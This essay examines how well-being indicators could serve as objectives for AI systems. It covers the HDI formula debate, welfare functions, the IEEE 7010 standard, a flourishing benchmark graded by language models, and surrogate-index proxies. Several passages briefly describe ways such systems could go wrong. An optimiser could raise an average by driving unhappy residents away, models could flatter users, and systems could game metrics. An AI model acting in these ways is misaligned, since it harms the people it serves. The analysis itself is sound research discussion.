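Even with equal weights, the designers have to choose a formula for combining the scores. Suppose one town scores 8 for health and 2 for trust, and another scores 5 for both. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by two, gives both towns 5. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the square root, gives the first town 4 and the second 5.

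| | Health | Trust | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 8 | 2 | (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 | √(8 × 2) = 4 |
| Second town | 5 | 5 | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5 | √(5 × 5) = 5 |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained in health always makes up for a point lost in trust. The geometric mean favours balance, so a point counts for more where the score is low. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a European Commission training course, gives the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. An extra point for water raises the geometric mean by about 4%, and an extra point for sanitation raises it by about 20%. If the country gains a point for water and loses one for sanitation, the arithmetic mean stays the same but the geometric mean falls by almost a third.

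### A year of life for 51 cents

In 2010 the UN Development Programme switched the HDI from the arithmetic to the geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor health with high income. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) reports how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the new index. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, the amount was $0.51 a year, so a policy that cut life expectancy by a year and raised annual income per person by slightly more than that would have raised the country's HDI. In the richest countries, the amount was about $9,000 a year.

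A geometric mean responds to percentage changes, and Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero. If a country scores 0.01 for income and 0.4 for health, raising the income score to 0.02 doubles it, so the health score could halve to 0.2 without lowering the index.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the HDI, rejected this reading in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and is not a social welfare function. Societies also value other things, so the index's trade-offs do not show what a life is worth. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that every composite index contains trade-offs, and that Rodríguez had defended the new formula by criticising those in the old one. Ravallion's point is decisive for an AI system, because a program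 that maximised the HDI would make the trade-offs regardless of what its designers intended the index to be.

Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, offers a better defence. An extra year of life is worth more to someone living it with an Italian income and education than with Zimbabwean ones, so it should add more to Italy's score. How urgently each country needs help is a separate question, and a rule that favours the worse off can still put Zimbabwe ahead.

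This explains why the figure differs between countries, but it doesn't make 52 cents a fair price for a year of life within Zimbabwe. That price depends heavily on where the income scale starts. Fleurbaey recommends that a score of zero represent a situation so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Changing the formula has drawbacks too. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the type of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly.

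### Weights from people's own choices

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, studied which trade-offs people would make themselves. They listed 136 aspects of well-being and showed more than 4,600 Americans pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer somewhat better health and the other much more free time, with everything else the same. Respondents said which they preferred and how strongly. Because a computer chose the aspects at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's answers.

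The well-being of the respondent's family had the most influence, with a coefficient of 0.46. Life satisfaction came 11th among 108 personal aspects. Freedom from anxiety, which Britain's official well-being survey measures, came 92nd with a coefficient of 0.13. When respondents voted on policies for the whole country, freedom from corruption and abuse of power ranked at the top and GDP near the bottom.

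Political groups sometimes disagreed sharply in their policy choices. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first of 131 aspects, while conservatives ranked it 113th. Respondents may also have given answers they were proud of, since they claimed to care little or nothing about social status. Some aspects also overlap, so an index that included both a family's well-being and its happiness would count part of the same good twice.

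A follow-up survey asked respondents to rate their lives on 126 aspects from 0 to 100, then to choose between small changes from those ratings, such as four more points of health or five more of financial security. The original version of *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that a point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice as much as a point of the average aspect, while a point of the top aspects, which concerned family, money and health, was typically worth 5 to 20 times as much. A revised version by Benjamin and colleagues, with 896 respondents, also ranks family, money and health highest. If these respondents are typical, a government that maximised life satisfaction alone would neglect much of what people want.

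Preferences varied far more within demographic groups than between them, and they depended on what people already had. Someone with little financial security would give up a lot for more of it, but less once she had enough. Weights estimated from small changes are therefore reliable only near people's starting circumstances. An optimiser with fixed weights would keep increasing financial security long after people had begun to prefer improvements in something else.

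### Nine people gain and one loses

Suppose a city has decided how to score each person's life from 0 to 10. It is considering a change that would raise nine people's scores by one point each and lower a tenth person's score by five.

The total rises by 4, so the change is an improvement if the city simply adds up the points. A WELLBY calculation works this way. Other social welfare functions give extra weight to people with low scores, and one formula covers many of them:

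social welfare = (average of every person's score^p)^(1/p)

If p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. The lower p is, the more the low scores matter. At p = 0, the geometric mean replaces the formula, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses this family of rules as objectives in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

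A city can also weight people's scores by rank, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In the table, the worst-off person's score has a weight of 10, the next 9, and so on down to 1. With a sufficiency threshold, points above it don't count, much as Bhutan's index ignores gains beyond what is enough. The table shows social welfare before and after the change for two starting points.

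| Rule | Everyone starts at 6 | The nine start at 4, the loser at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, divided by ten | 6.0 → 6.4, better | 4.6 → 5.0, better |
| Mild priority for the worse off (p = ½) | 6.0 → 6.2, better | 4.5 → 5.0, better |
| Stronger priority (geometric mean) | 6.0 → 5.8, worse | 4.4 → 5.0, better |
| Weights by rank | 6.0 → 5.9, worse | 4.1 → 5.0, better |
| Sufficiency threshold of 5 | 5.0 → 4.6, worse | 4.1 → 5.0, better |
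| Sufficiency threshold of 7 | 6.0 → 6.4, better | 4.3 → 5.0, better |
| Worst-off first | 6.0 → 1.0, worse | 4.0 → 5.0, better |

If everyone starts at 6, the tenth person ends up at 1, and the rules give different answers. The city has to specify how strongly it favours the worse off, because a mild priority supports the change but a stronger one opposes it. Raising the sufficiency threshold from 5 to 7 also reverses the answer.

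Defenders of the plain sum can point out that it already favours poor people when a government hands out money, since £100 raises a poor person's well-being by more than a rich person's. On this view, giving poor people's well-being extra weight would count their poverty twice. Britain's Green Book follows the same logic, according to Fleurbaey. It allows extra weight for the poor because money matters more to them, but none for people whose well-being is low. The objection is that when one person falls from 6 to 1 so that nine others can be slightly better off, she gets nothing in return. Even Richard Layard, a leading advocate of the sum, recommends special attention to the most miserable.

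A rule that puts the worst-off person first protects her from any loss, but it would block a change that gave nine other people four points each and lowered her score by a hundredth of a point. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) mentions the rule's "extremist nature" and variants that relax it.

With life-satisfaction scores, a preference for the worse off is also hard to distinguish from a belief about the scale. One official might use p = ½ because she thinks miserable people deserve priority, and another because he thinks the step from 1 to 2 is a bigger change in satisfaction than the step from 8 to 9. If both are right, the city should favour low scores more strongly than either proposes.

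The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose that half the people in one town score 8 for both health and trust, and the other half score 2 for both. In another town, half the people score 8 for health and 2 for trust, and the other half score the reverse. Both towns average 5 for health and 5 for trust, so a dashboard of averages shows no difference. But in the first town, half the people are badly off in both. To detect this, statisticians have to combine each person's scores before combining results across people, which requires data on health and trust from the same people.

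### Who counts as part of the population?

Maximising the average is the same as maximising the total for a fixed group of ten people, but not when the number of people changes. After the city's change, nine people are at 7 and one is at 1, for an average of 6.4. If the person at 1 moves away or dies, the average rises to 7, just as emigration can raise Bhutan's index. A system that maximised the average could therefore raise it by making life difficult for unhappy residents until they left.

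If a woman who scores 1 dies, the total falls from 64 to 63. Whether her death counts as a loss depends on which score analysts treat as no better than being dead. But a total can also rise simply because there are more people. A hundred people at 1 have a higher total than ten people at 7, by 100 points to 70. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. Using the average avoids this conclusion, but if everyone else is at 7, the birth of a child who will live at 6 counts as a loss, even though the child is glad to be alive and nobody is worse off.

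For short periods, a city can avoid most of these problems by fixing the list of people in advance. It could judge its home visits by the well-being of everyone over 75 who lived alone there in January, including those who later moved. It could count deaths separately and not allow the system to accept more of them in exchange for higher scores.

A decision about a forest or a reservoir will affect people who are not yet born. They can't answer surveys, and the decision may change how many of them there will be. The UN group's dashboard instead tracks the resources that the present generation will leave them. Statisticians can measure a forest today, but they still need to know how much of it future people will require. A single number would also need an exchange rate between the forest and the satisfaction of people alive now. Discounting gives benefits less weight the later they arrive.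 At a constant 1.5% a year, 100 WELLBYs a century from now count as about 23 today.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Some people doubt that any rule can combine people's interests fairly, because of a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose three residents score three plans from 0 to 10.

| | Home visits | Lunch club | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Tom | 4 | 6 | 5 |
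| Mei | 5 | 4 | 6 |

If the city uses only each resident's ranking of the plans, majority voting goes in a circle, because Rosa and Mei prefer the visits to the lunch club, Rosa and Tom prefer the lunch club to the bus, and Tom and Mei prefer the bus to the visits.

Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society and also meet three conditions. The rule must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always determine the result.

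Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings, which do not show whether Rosa gains more from the visits than Tom loses. The scores in the table supply that information. The visits total 17 points and the other plans 15 each, so the visits have the highest sum. The theorem therefore does not rule out WELLBYs or the other social welfare functions in this section.

But they do rely on people using the scale the same way. If Rosa's 8 is what the others would call 5.5, the visits total 14.5 and come last. The theorem still applies when the numbers can't be compared between people.

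Arrow's result is more of a problem for choosing the weights. Liberals and conservatives can each rank the environment against other goods, but there is no agreed scale for comparing how much each group's ranking matters. Decancq and Lugo conclude that any single index will judge some people's lives by values they don't share, whoever chooses it. Fleurbaey would publish several indicators, one for each major school of thought about justice.

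Another option they discuss is to accept a wide range of weights and rank one case above another only when every weight in the range gives that order. An AI system could apply the same test to the rules for combining people. If the nine start at 4 and the loser at 10, every rule in the earlier table favors the change, so the system could go ahead. If everyone starts at 6, the rules give different answers, so the system would have to pass the decision to an official, who could begin by asking why one person has to lose five points.

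## How are AI systems assessed against well-being indicators?

A city has to find out how an AI system affects people before it can weigh their gains against their losses, whatever rule it uses. An engineering standard called IEEE 7010 recommends surveying people before and after they start using the system. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, testers more often grade the answers on how well they would support a good life. This is much faster and cheaper than surveying people over time, but it doesn't show whether anyone's life has improved.

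### The IEEE 7010 standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010 in May 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, explain how it works. They belonged to the group that wrote it. IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which is weaker than a full standard but stronger than a guide. An assessment has five activities:

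1. The organisation describes what its system does, who will use it and who else it might affect, then asks those people what benefits and harms they expect.
2. It chooses indicators for the likely effects and puts them on a dashboard.
3. It collects data before people start using the system and again afterwards, both from the people affected and from similar people who are not.
4. It compares the results and uses them to improve the system.
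5. It repeats the process, with better indicators and data each time.

The indicators cover twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Organisations take them from established surveys where they can. For each indicator, they record its source, its domain, why they chose it and whether they changed it. They sometimes need to change an indicator because one designed for a whole nation may not suit a product that only a few thousand people use.

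Suppose an app raises its users' life satisfaction by 0.05 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a study would need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a narrower question, such as how often users saw a friend last week, a much smaller study might detect an effect. But the organisation could not compare the answers with national figures for life satisfaction, and seeing friends more often may not make people's lives better overall.

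### An AI assistant for parents

*Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) uses an invented company to show what such an assessment could involve. The company is developing an AI assistant that suggests games, stories to read aloud and online content for children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families most, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children and that children will become addicted to screens. It consults parents, nurseries, regulators, local government and civil society groups in the city where it plans a pilot.

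The company could then put the hours that parents and children spend together on its dashboard. Suppose families in the pilot average 10 hours a week before they get the assistant and 9 hours six months later. Over the same months, similar families without it go from 10 hours to 9.5. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(9 − 10) − (9.5 − 10) = −0.5 hours a week

Half of the fall would probably have happened anyway, and the rest may be due to the assistant, unless many parents signed up because they had just started working longer hours. Choosing at random which families get the assistant first would rule out that explanation, and Havrda and Rakova list randomised trials among the methods AI developers could borrow from policy evaluation. IEEE 7010 recommends a comparison group of similar people, which would not rule it out. Schiff and colleagues accept that it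 is hard to attribute a change to one product, but argue that organisations should improve their assessments rather than abandon them.

Even with a reliable estimate, the company would still have to decide what to do. The children might have learned more words while losing half an hour a week with their parents. IEEE 7010 sets no threshold for an acceptable loss and does not certify products. The company assesses its own assistant and could complete all five activities, find that families were worse off, and keep selling the assistant. Schiff and colleagues suggest that following the standard could reduce a company's legal liability or help it win government contracts. These benefits give companies a reason to carry out an assessment, but not necessarily a thorough one.

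### Who has used it?

There is little public evidence that anyone has used IEEE 7010, the standard for assessing how AI systems affect well-being. Schiff and colleagues knew of no case studies in 2020, which is unsurprising for a new standard. But its entry in the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *IEEE 7010-2020*, still listed no use cases in May 2026. Some companies may have used the standard without telling the OECD, especially if they didn't like the results.

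IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active and offers it free of charge, but the working group behind it has no current projects. IEEE removes standards from active status if nobody revises them within ten years, which for this one means by 2030. The follow-up, IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, invites companies, researchers and community groups to produce guides, workshops and possibly new standards. One of its aims is to "provably align" technology with human well-being, which would require far stronger evidence than an IEEE 7010 assessment usually provides.

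### From ethical principles to measurements

By 2019 more than 20 companies had published principles or guidelines for AI, according to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020). Engineers cannot test a product against a principle such as Google's "Be socially beneficial". Schiff and colleagues recommend well-being assessments as a way to put such principles into practice, and illustrate this with AI in forest restoration.

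Havrda and Rakova turn this into a more detailed proposal. They suggest measurements for eight principles that other researchers found across 36 sets of AI guidelines. The principles include privacy, accountability, fairness and human control of technology. For privacy, the company with the parenting assistant could ask how many parents know what data it collects, and check that it stores only what it needs. For accountability, it could make good documentation part of its engineers' performance reviews. Havrda and Rakova also want governments and civil rights groups to take part in the testing, so that developers are not the only judges of their own products.

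But well-being surveys can't detect every wrong that people suffer. If the assistant secretly recorded family conversations and used them to make better suggestions, parents might become more satisfied even though it had violated their privacy. Havrda and Rakova therefore present their assessment as an addition to other safeguards, such as privacy law. They also warn that people game metrics.

Designers face more practical problems. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes seven, including deciding which aspects of well-being matter for a product, tracing changes in them to particular features, and measuring them continuously. Designers also need to turn people's experiences into numbers, find product changes that improve well-being, and trade one goal against another. A mother might tell an interviewer that the parenting assistant makes her feel guilty when she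 is too tired to play. Her comment could be more useful to the company than a thousand star ratings, but according to the paper, designers lack methods for connecting such interviews to large-scale metrics.

The seventh problem is that the assistant can change faster than its effects can be measured. If the company updates the assistant every week, a child will have used 52 versions by the time anyone checks whether she reads better than she did a year earlier. The company may be unable to tell which version helped her. It will also be tempted to judge each update by something it can measure within the week, such as how often families open the app.

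### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Tests of language models give quicker results because they don't involve users. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, asked 28 models 1,229 questions and graded the answers. Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations, directed the work.

Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions (character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health and finances) come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. The seventh is faith. The program's director, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, regards religious community as one path to flourishing but not a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith because of research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, and because many believers consider faith central to a good life.

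More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from tests in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice, such as what to do after accidentally damaging a neighbour's belongings. Other language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, grade the advice. Each acts as an expert in one dimension and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user could act on the advice. Harmful advice and refusals to answer score zero.

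A model gets three marks in each dimension: one for questions with a correct answer, one for advice, and one for how well its answers to questions from other dimensions deal with this one. An answer about retirement savings can earn a mark for relationships, for example, if it suggests talking to one's family. The score for the dimension is the geometric mean of the three marks. OpenAI's o3 got 74, 43 and 25 for faith:

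faith score = ∛(74 × 43 × 25) = 43

The overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimensions. Scores ranged from 44 to 72, with o3 highest. Hilliard and colleagues set a target of 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". They chose the geometric mean because it favours balanced scores, but in practice the formula matters less than the choice of dimensions. An ordinary average would have raised o3's score to 73, while leaving out faith, in which the 28 models averaged only 35, would have raised it to 78.

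The grading of advice is a bigger concern. The table compares o3 with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta that came last.

| Model | Health: questions with a correct answer | Health: advice | Finance: questions with a correct answer | Finance: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 92 | 94 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 88 | 26 | 78 |

The health questions each have four possible answers, so Llama did no better than guessing. Yet the judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100, almost as high as o3's score. The requests for advice may have been easy, but the judges may also have rewarded a helpful tone and missed medical errors. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare the judges' scores with those of human experts. They also note that one of the judges comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, and that research is divided on whether models favour related models.

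### What do higher scores mean?

Gloo has since repeated the test on newer models, covering 20 in its *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) and 36 in its *FAI Insights Report* (2026), where the best scored 83 to 84. The average faith score rose from 35 in the first round to 80 in June 2026. Models have improved, but a rise that large suggests the test or the grading may have changed too. Gloo's December 2025 report gave the range for the original 28 models as the high 40s to the high 80s, whereas the overall scores in the original paper ran from 44 to 72.

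Scores can also change even when the model is supposed to be the same. Gloo tested five models in December and June. Three kept their overall scores, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3 235B each fell from 83 to 79. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions that have a correct answer dropped from 83% to 37%. Gloo used the same two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in both rounds, but it cannot control changes their developer makes to them.

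The scores depend even more on whose idea of a good life the judges apply. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a second version of the benchmark that grades answers by Christian standards. In June, all 36 models scored lower on it than on the first version. GPT-5.2 fell only from 82 to 78, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost 19 points. The average score for faith fell from 80 to 50.

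Gloo concludes that the models lean towards secular assumptions and so are not neutral about values. That matters to a church that wants a chatbot for pastoral care. But for a public service, a low score on the Christian version may be a good sign, because a city's chatbot should probably not give a Muslim or an atheist Christian advice they haven't asked for. The traditional code of conduct in Bhutan's index raises a similar difficulty.

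### Good answers and better lives

The benchmark grades a model's answers, while population indicators record what happens to people, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a lonely man asks a chatbot every evening how to make friends, and each answer would score 90. If he enjoys the conversations so much that he stops going out, he will be lonelier after a year, but the chatbot's score will be the same because the benchmark grades each answer separately. The benchmark also leaves out effects on people who never use the chatbot, such as those who lose their jobs to AI. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require following them over time.

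In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) propose assessing AI by its effect on people's flourishing. They would measure flourishing with a 12-question survey, with two questions for each of Harvard's six domains, and ideally test AI products in randomised trials. They ask developers to consider both a model's answers and the product's design, and they ask users to consider how much they use the product, how it affects their knowledge, and what sort of people they are becoming. They also support benchmarks, which they consider imperfect but better than nothing. VanderWeele reports consulting fees from Gloo, and Harvard receives licensing revenue from the company.

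VanderWeele and Teubner want chatbots to send users back to friends, family and counsellors more often. They also argue that companies should stop developing most or all companion chatbots, since these probably weaken human relationships in the long run. They admit that the long-term effects still need testing, so they make this recommendation without yet having the evidence they ask for.

Some evidence suggests that a model's answers affect people's lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had influenced their lives positively overall. But people can't easily tell how their lives would have gone without AI, and someone who likes a chatbot may overestimate how much it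 has helped.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides the closest link between a model's behaviour and its users' well-being. In this month-long randomised trial, chatbots that sought a relationship with users improved their mood briefly but did not improve their longer-term psychological and social health. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose judging AI by a "Return on Flourishing" and note that few studies estimate the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

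None of these studies shows that a higher benchmark score leads to better lives. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to use either a high-scoring or a low-scoring model and have them take VanderWeele's survey before the trial and a year later. If the two groups fared equally well, the benchmark would be a poor proxy for flourishing, even if its judges graded the answers carefully.

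### Positive alignment

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers should also aim for flourishing. It compares alignment today with psychology when the field concentrated on mental illness and had not yet begun to study what makes life go well. A model that breaks no safety rule can still flatter its users, distract them or leave them dependent on it.

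Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that giving people what they prefer is not enough. Users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to understanding the subject, and a model trained on their ratings will learn to provide both. As AI systems take on more varied work, developers can't list every harm in advance, but a system that understands what is good for people might avoid harms that nobody thought to prohibit. They compare such a system to a doctor, who does more than follow a patient's instructions but leaves the final choice to the patient.

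The comparison has limits, because patients usually know what they want from a doctor, while people disagree far more about what makes a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people agree more easily on what AI should not do. They warn that a model designed to promote flourishing could push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They therefore want users and communities to choose the goals, and many separate institutions to share oversight, so that no single company or government decides for everyone.

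Letting users choose doesn't settle every case. Suppose a woman sets her chatbot to help her become a better writer, then asks it late one night to write her essay. Refusing would serve the goal she chose but override what she wants now. Laukkonen and colleagues would give her considered, long-term aims more weight, as long as she has agreed to this. But most people never change a product's settings, so the company would still choose for them by setting the default.

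Laukkonen and colleagues criticise current benchmarks for grading single answers and call for studies that follow people over time. Because such studies are slow, they also suggest quicker signs of progress, such as whether users feel more capable and in control, or can later do a task without help. For the woman with the essay, a developer could check whether her next essay, written alone, was better. The developer would learn more about the chatbot's effect on her from this than from grading its reply, but would still need to find out whether such short-term gains predict how people's lives go later.

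## How could a population indicator become an AI system's objective?

A national life-satisfaction figure is published once a year and averages over the whole population. An AI system that ranks posts or schedules home visits makes decisions every second or every week, about one person at a time. If a million people each open an app five times a day, its ranking system makes about 1.8 billion decisions between one annual figure and the next, and the figure doesn't show which of them helped. Publishing it daily would not solve the problem, because in a country of ten million adults, raising one person's life satisfaction by a full point raises the national average by 0.0000001 points. Developers therefore need a proxy that the system can calculate for each decision.

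### From a yearly survey to a weekly list

Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* sets out a general procedure, drawn partly from Facebook's attempt to promote "meaningful social interactions". With some statistical detail added, the city that sends visitors to older residents could follow it like this:

1. The city chooses the outcome, here each resident's life satisfaction a year from now.
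2. It surveys a sample of residents, because it can't question all 10,000 every week.
3. It looks for quick proxies that it can record for everyone, such as how often a resident goes out or talks to a friend.
4. It trains a model on the surveyed residents to predict later life satisfaction from the proxies.
5. It makes the predicted score, perhaps with other terms and limits, the objective of the system that draws up the visiting list.
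6. It regularly surveys a fresh sample to check that the predictions still hold, and changes the objective if they don't.

Partnership on AI considers the first step the most important one for involving the people affected, but admits that it isn't obvious how a platform would ask a billion users what to optimise for. The third step requires the system to estimate the proxy for actions it has not yet taken, so a score that a resident enters after a visit is useful only if the system can forecast it.

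Researchers keep finding new proxies for well-being. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) analysed 405,448 video clips recorded over a week by 233 volunteers' phones. The volunteers' average smiling on each day of the week had a correlation of 0.92 with happiness in national surveys. But that correlation rests on only seven data points, and a group pattern doesn't show that someone who smiles more than her neighbour is happier, let alone more satisfied with her life. Asking people is more direct, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites studies in which questionnaires reflected users' preferences better than their behaviour did. However, few users answer questionnaires.

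### How many people does the survey have to reach?

To find out whether a new objective improves lives, the city has to compare people under the new system with similar people under the old one. The number it needs depends on how much answers vary and how small a difference it wants to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm if the change does nothing. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. A standard deviation of 2 is realistic for life satisfaction. In five surveys of students at Delft University of Technology, van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2023), in *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing*, found values between 1.9 and 2.1. For a gain of 0.05 points, like the app's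 in the earlier example, the formula gives:

2 × 2.8² × (2 ÷ 0.05)² = 2 × 7.84 × 1,600 = 25,088 people per group

| Difference in life satisfaction | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 251 |
| 0.1 points | 6,272 |
| 0.05 points | 25,088 |
| 0.01 points | 627,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people. If the same people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first score reduces the number needed from 25,088 to about 16,000.

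The city has too few residents even to compare two ways of choosing whom to visit. It could split its 10,000 older residents into two equal groups and give each group 200 visits a week, always to the same people. If the new method adds half a point for each person it selects, the average for that group rises by only 0.02 points, and detecting this would take about 157,000 people per group. The city can't compare only the people who get visits, because the two methods select different kinds of people.

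Large platforms have enough users to measure a small effect on life satisfaction, but they test too many changes to do this reliably for each one. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Testing 10,000 changes for a 0.05-point effect would take about 500 million survey answers. Even if none of the changes had any effect, about 250 would appear by chance to raise life satisfaction and another 250 to lower it.

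### Predicting a slow outcome from quick ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to estimate a long-term effect without waiting for it. They combine two sets of data. In the first, researchers know people's short-term results and their eventual outcome, but not who received the treatment. In the second, usually an experiment, they know who received the treatment and the short-term results, but not yet the outcome. The surrogate index is the eventual outcome that the first data set predicts from a person's short-term results. In the simplest case:

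predicted long-term effect = the sum, over every proxy, of (change in the outcome per unit of the proxy × effect of the treatment on the proxy)

For example, the city's past surveys might show that one more outing a week is associated with life satisfaction 0.2 points higher a year later, and one more weekly chat with a friend is associated with a 0.1-point increase. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a month of visits adds half an outing and one chat a week. The predicted effect on life satisfaction is (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.2 points, and the city gets this estimate eleven months before it could measure the effect directly.

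Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s job-training programme for people on welfare in California. A randomised trial in Riverside had placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. The researchers set aside the long-term outcomes for both groups and predicted them using data from three other places. Results from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of estimates based on the actual outcomes.

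The method relies on three assumptions. Assignment to treatment must be as good as random within the trial, which a lottery ensures. The link between proxies and outcome must be the same in both data sets, so past surveys of healthy 75-year-olds may not help predict outcomes for frail 90-year-olds. Once researchers know someone's proxies, knowing whether she received the treatment must not help them predict her outcome. This third assumption, called surrogacy, is the most likely to fail.

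*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways a surrogate index can misstate a treatment's effect. First, something unmeasured may affect both the proxies and the outcome. If fit residents go out more and are also more satisfied, an outing itself may add only 0.05 points instead of 0.2, and the visits' true effect would be 0.125 points, not the 0.2 that the index shows. Second, the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that the proxies miss. For example, residents may come to rely on the visitor and, some months later, stop phoning their sisters. If that lowers their life satisfaction by 0.3 points, the visits lower it by 0.1 points overall while the index still shows a gain of 0.2. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

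The city could not discover this from its two data sets, because neither records both the visits and the later life satisfaction of the same people. It could only limit the possible error by making an assumption. If the city is confident that visits change life satisfaction by no more than 0.1 points through other routes, and the other two assumptions hold, the true effect is between 0.1 and 0.3 points. The smaller standard errors do not reflect this uncertainty.

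### What companies have learned about proxies

Companies have tested short-term proxies on a large scale, with fairly good results. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a study of 200 experiments at Netflix in which predictions after 14 days agreed with outcomes after 63 days 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about a fifth of the recommended launches would have been mistakes. A good proxy can also help decide whom to target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), where the goal was revenue over 18 months, a policy trained on a surrogate index detectably beat the status quo, while one trained directly on early revenue did not.

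Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the long-term outcome itself.

These findings are less reassuring for well-being. Companies mostly want to predict revenue or continued use of a product, and early revenue or use is an obvious guide to both, whereas even an early life-satisfaction score is slow and expensive to collect. The experts also named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where effects reverse, and a system designed to improve users' well-being would often make such changes.

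The Goodhart effect is another risk. One participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, activity on day 7 will rise, but users may be no more likely to stay. Early proxies also cannot capture the whole effect of a permanent change, because it keeps affecting people after the experiment ends. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment. For the city, this would mean keeping some residents on the old system for a year, even if the new one looked better.

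### A sum, a limit or a final check

Once the city can predict life satisfaction, it still has to choose the form of the objective. The table shows three possible plans for a month of visits.

| Plan | Predicted gain in life satisfaction, in total points | Housebound residents who get no visit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 50 |
| C | 85 | 0 |

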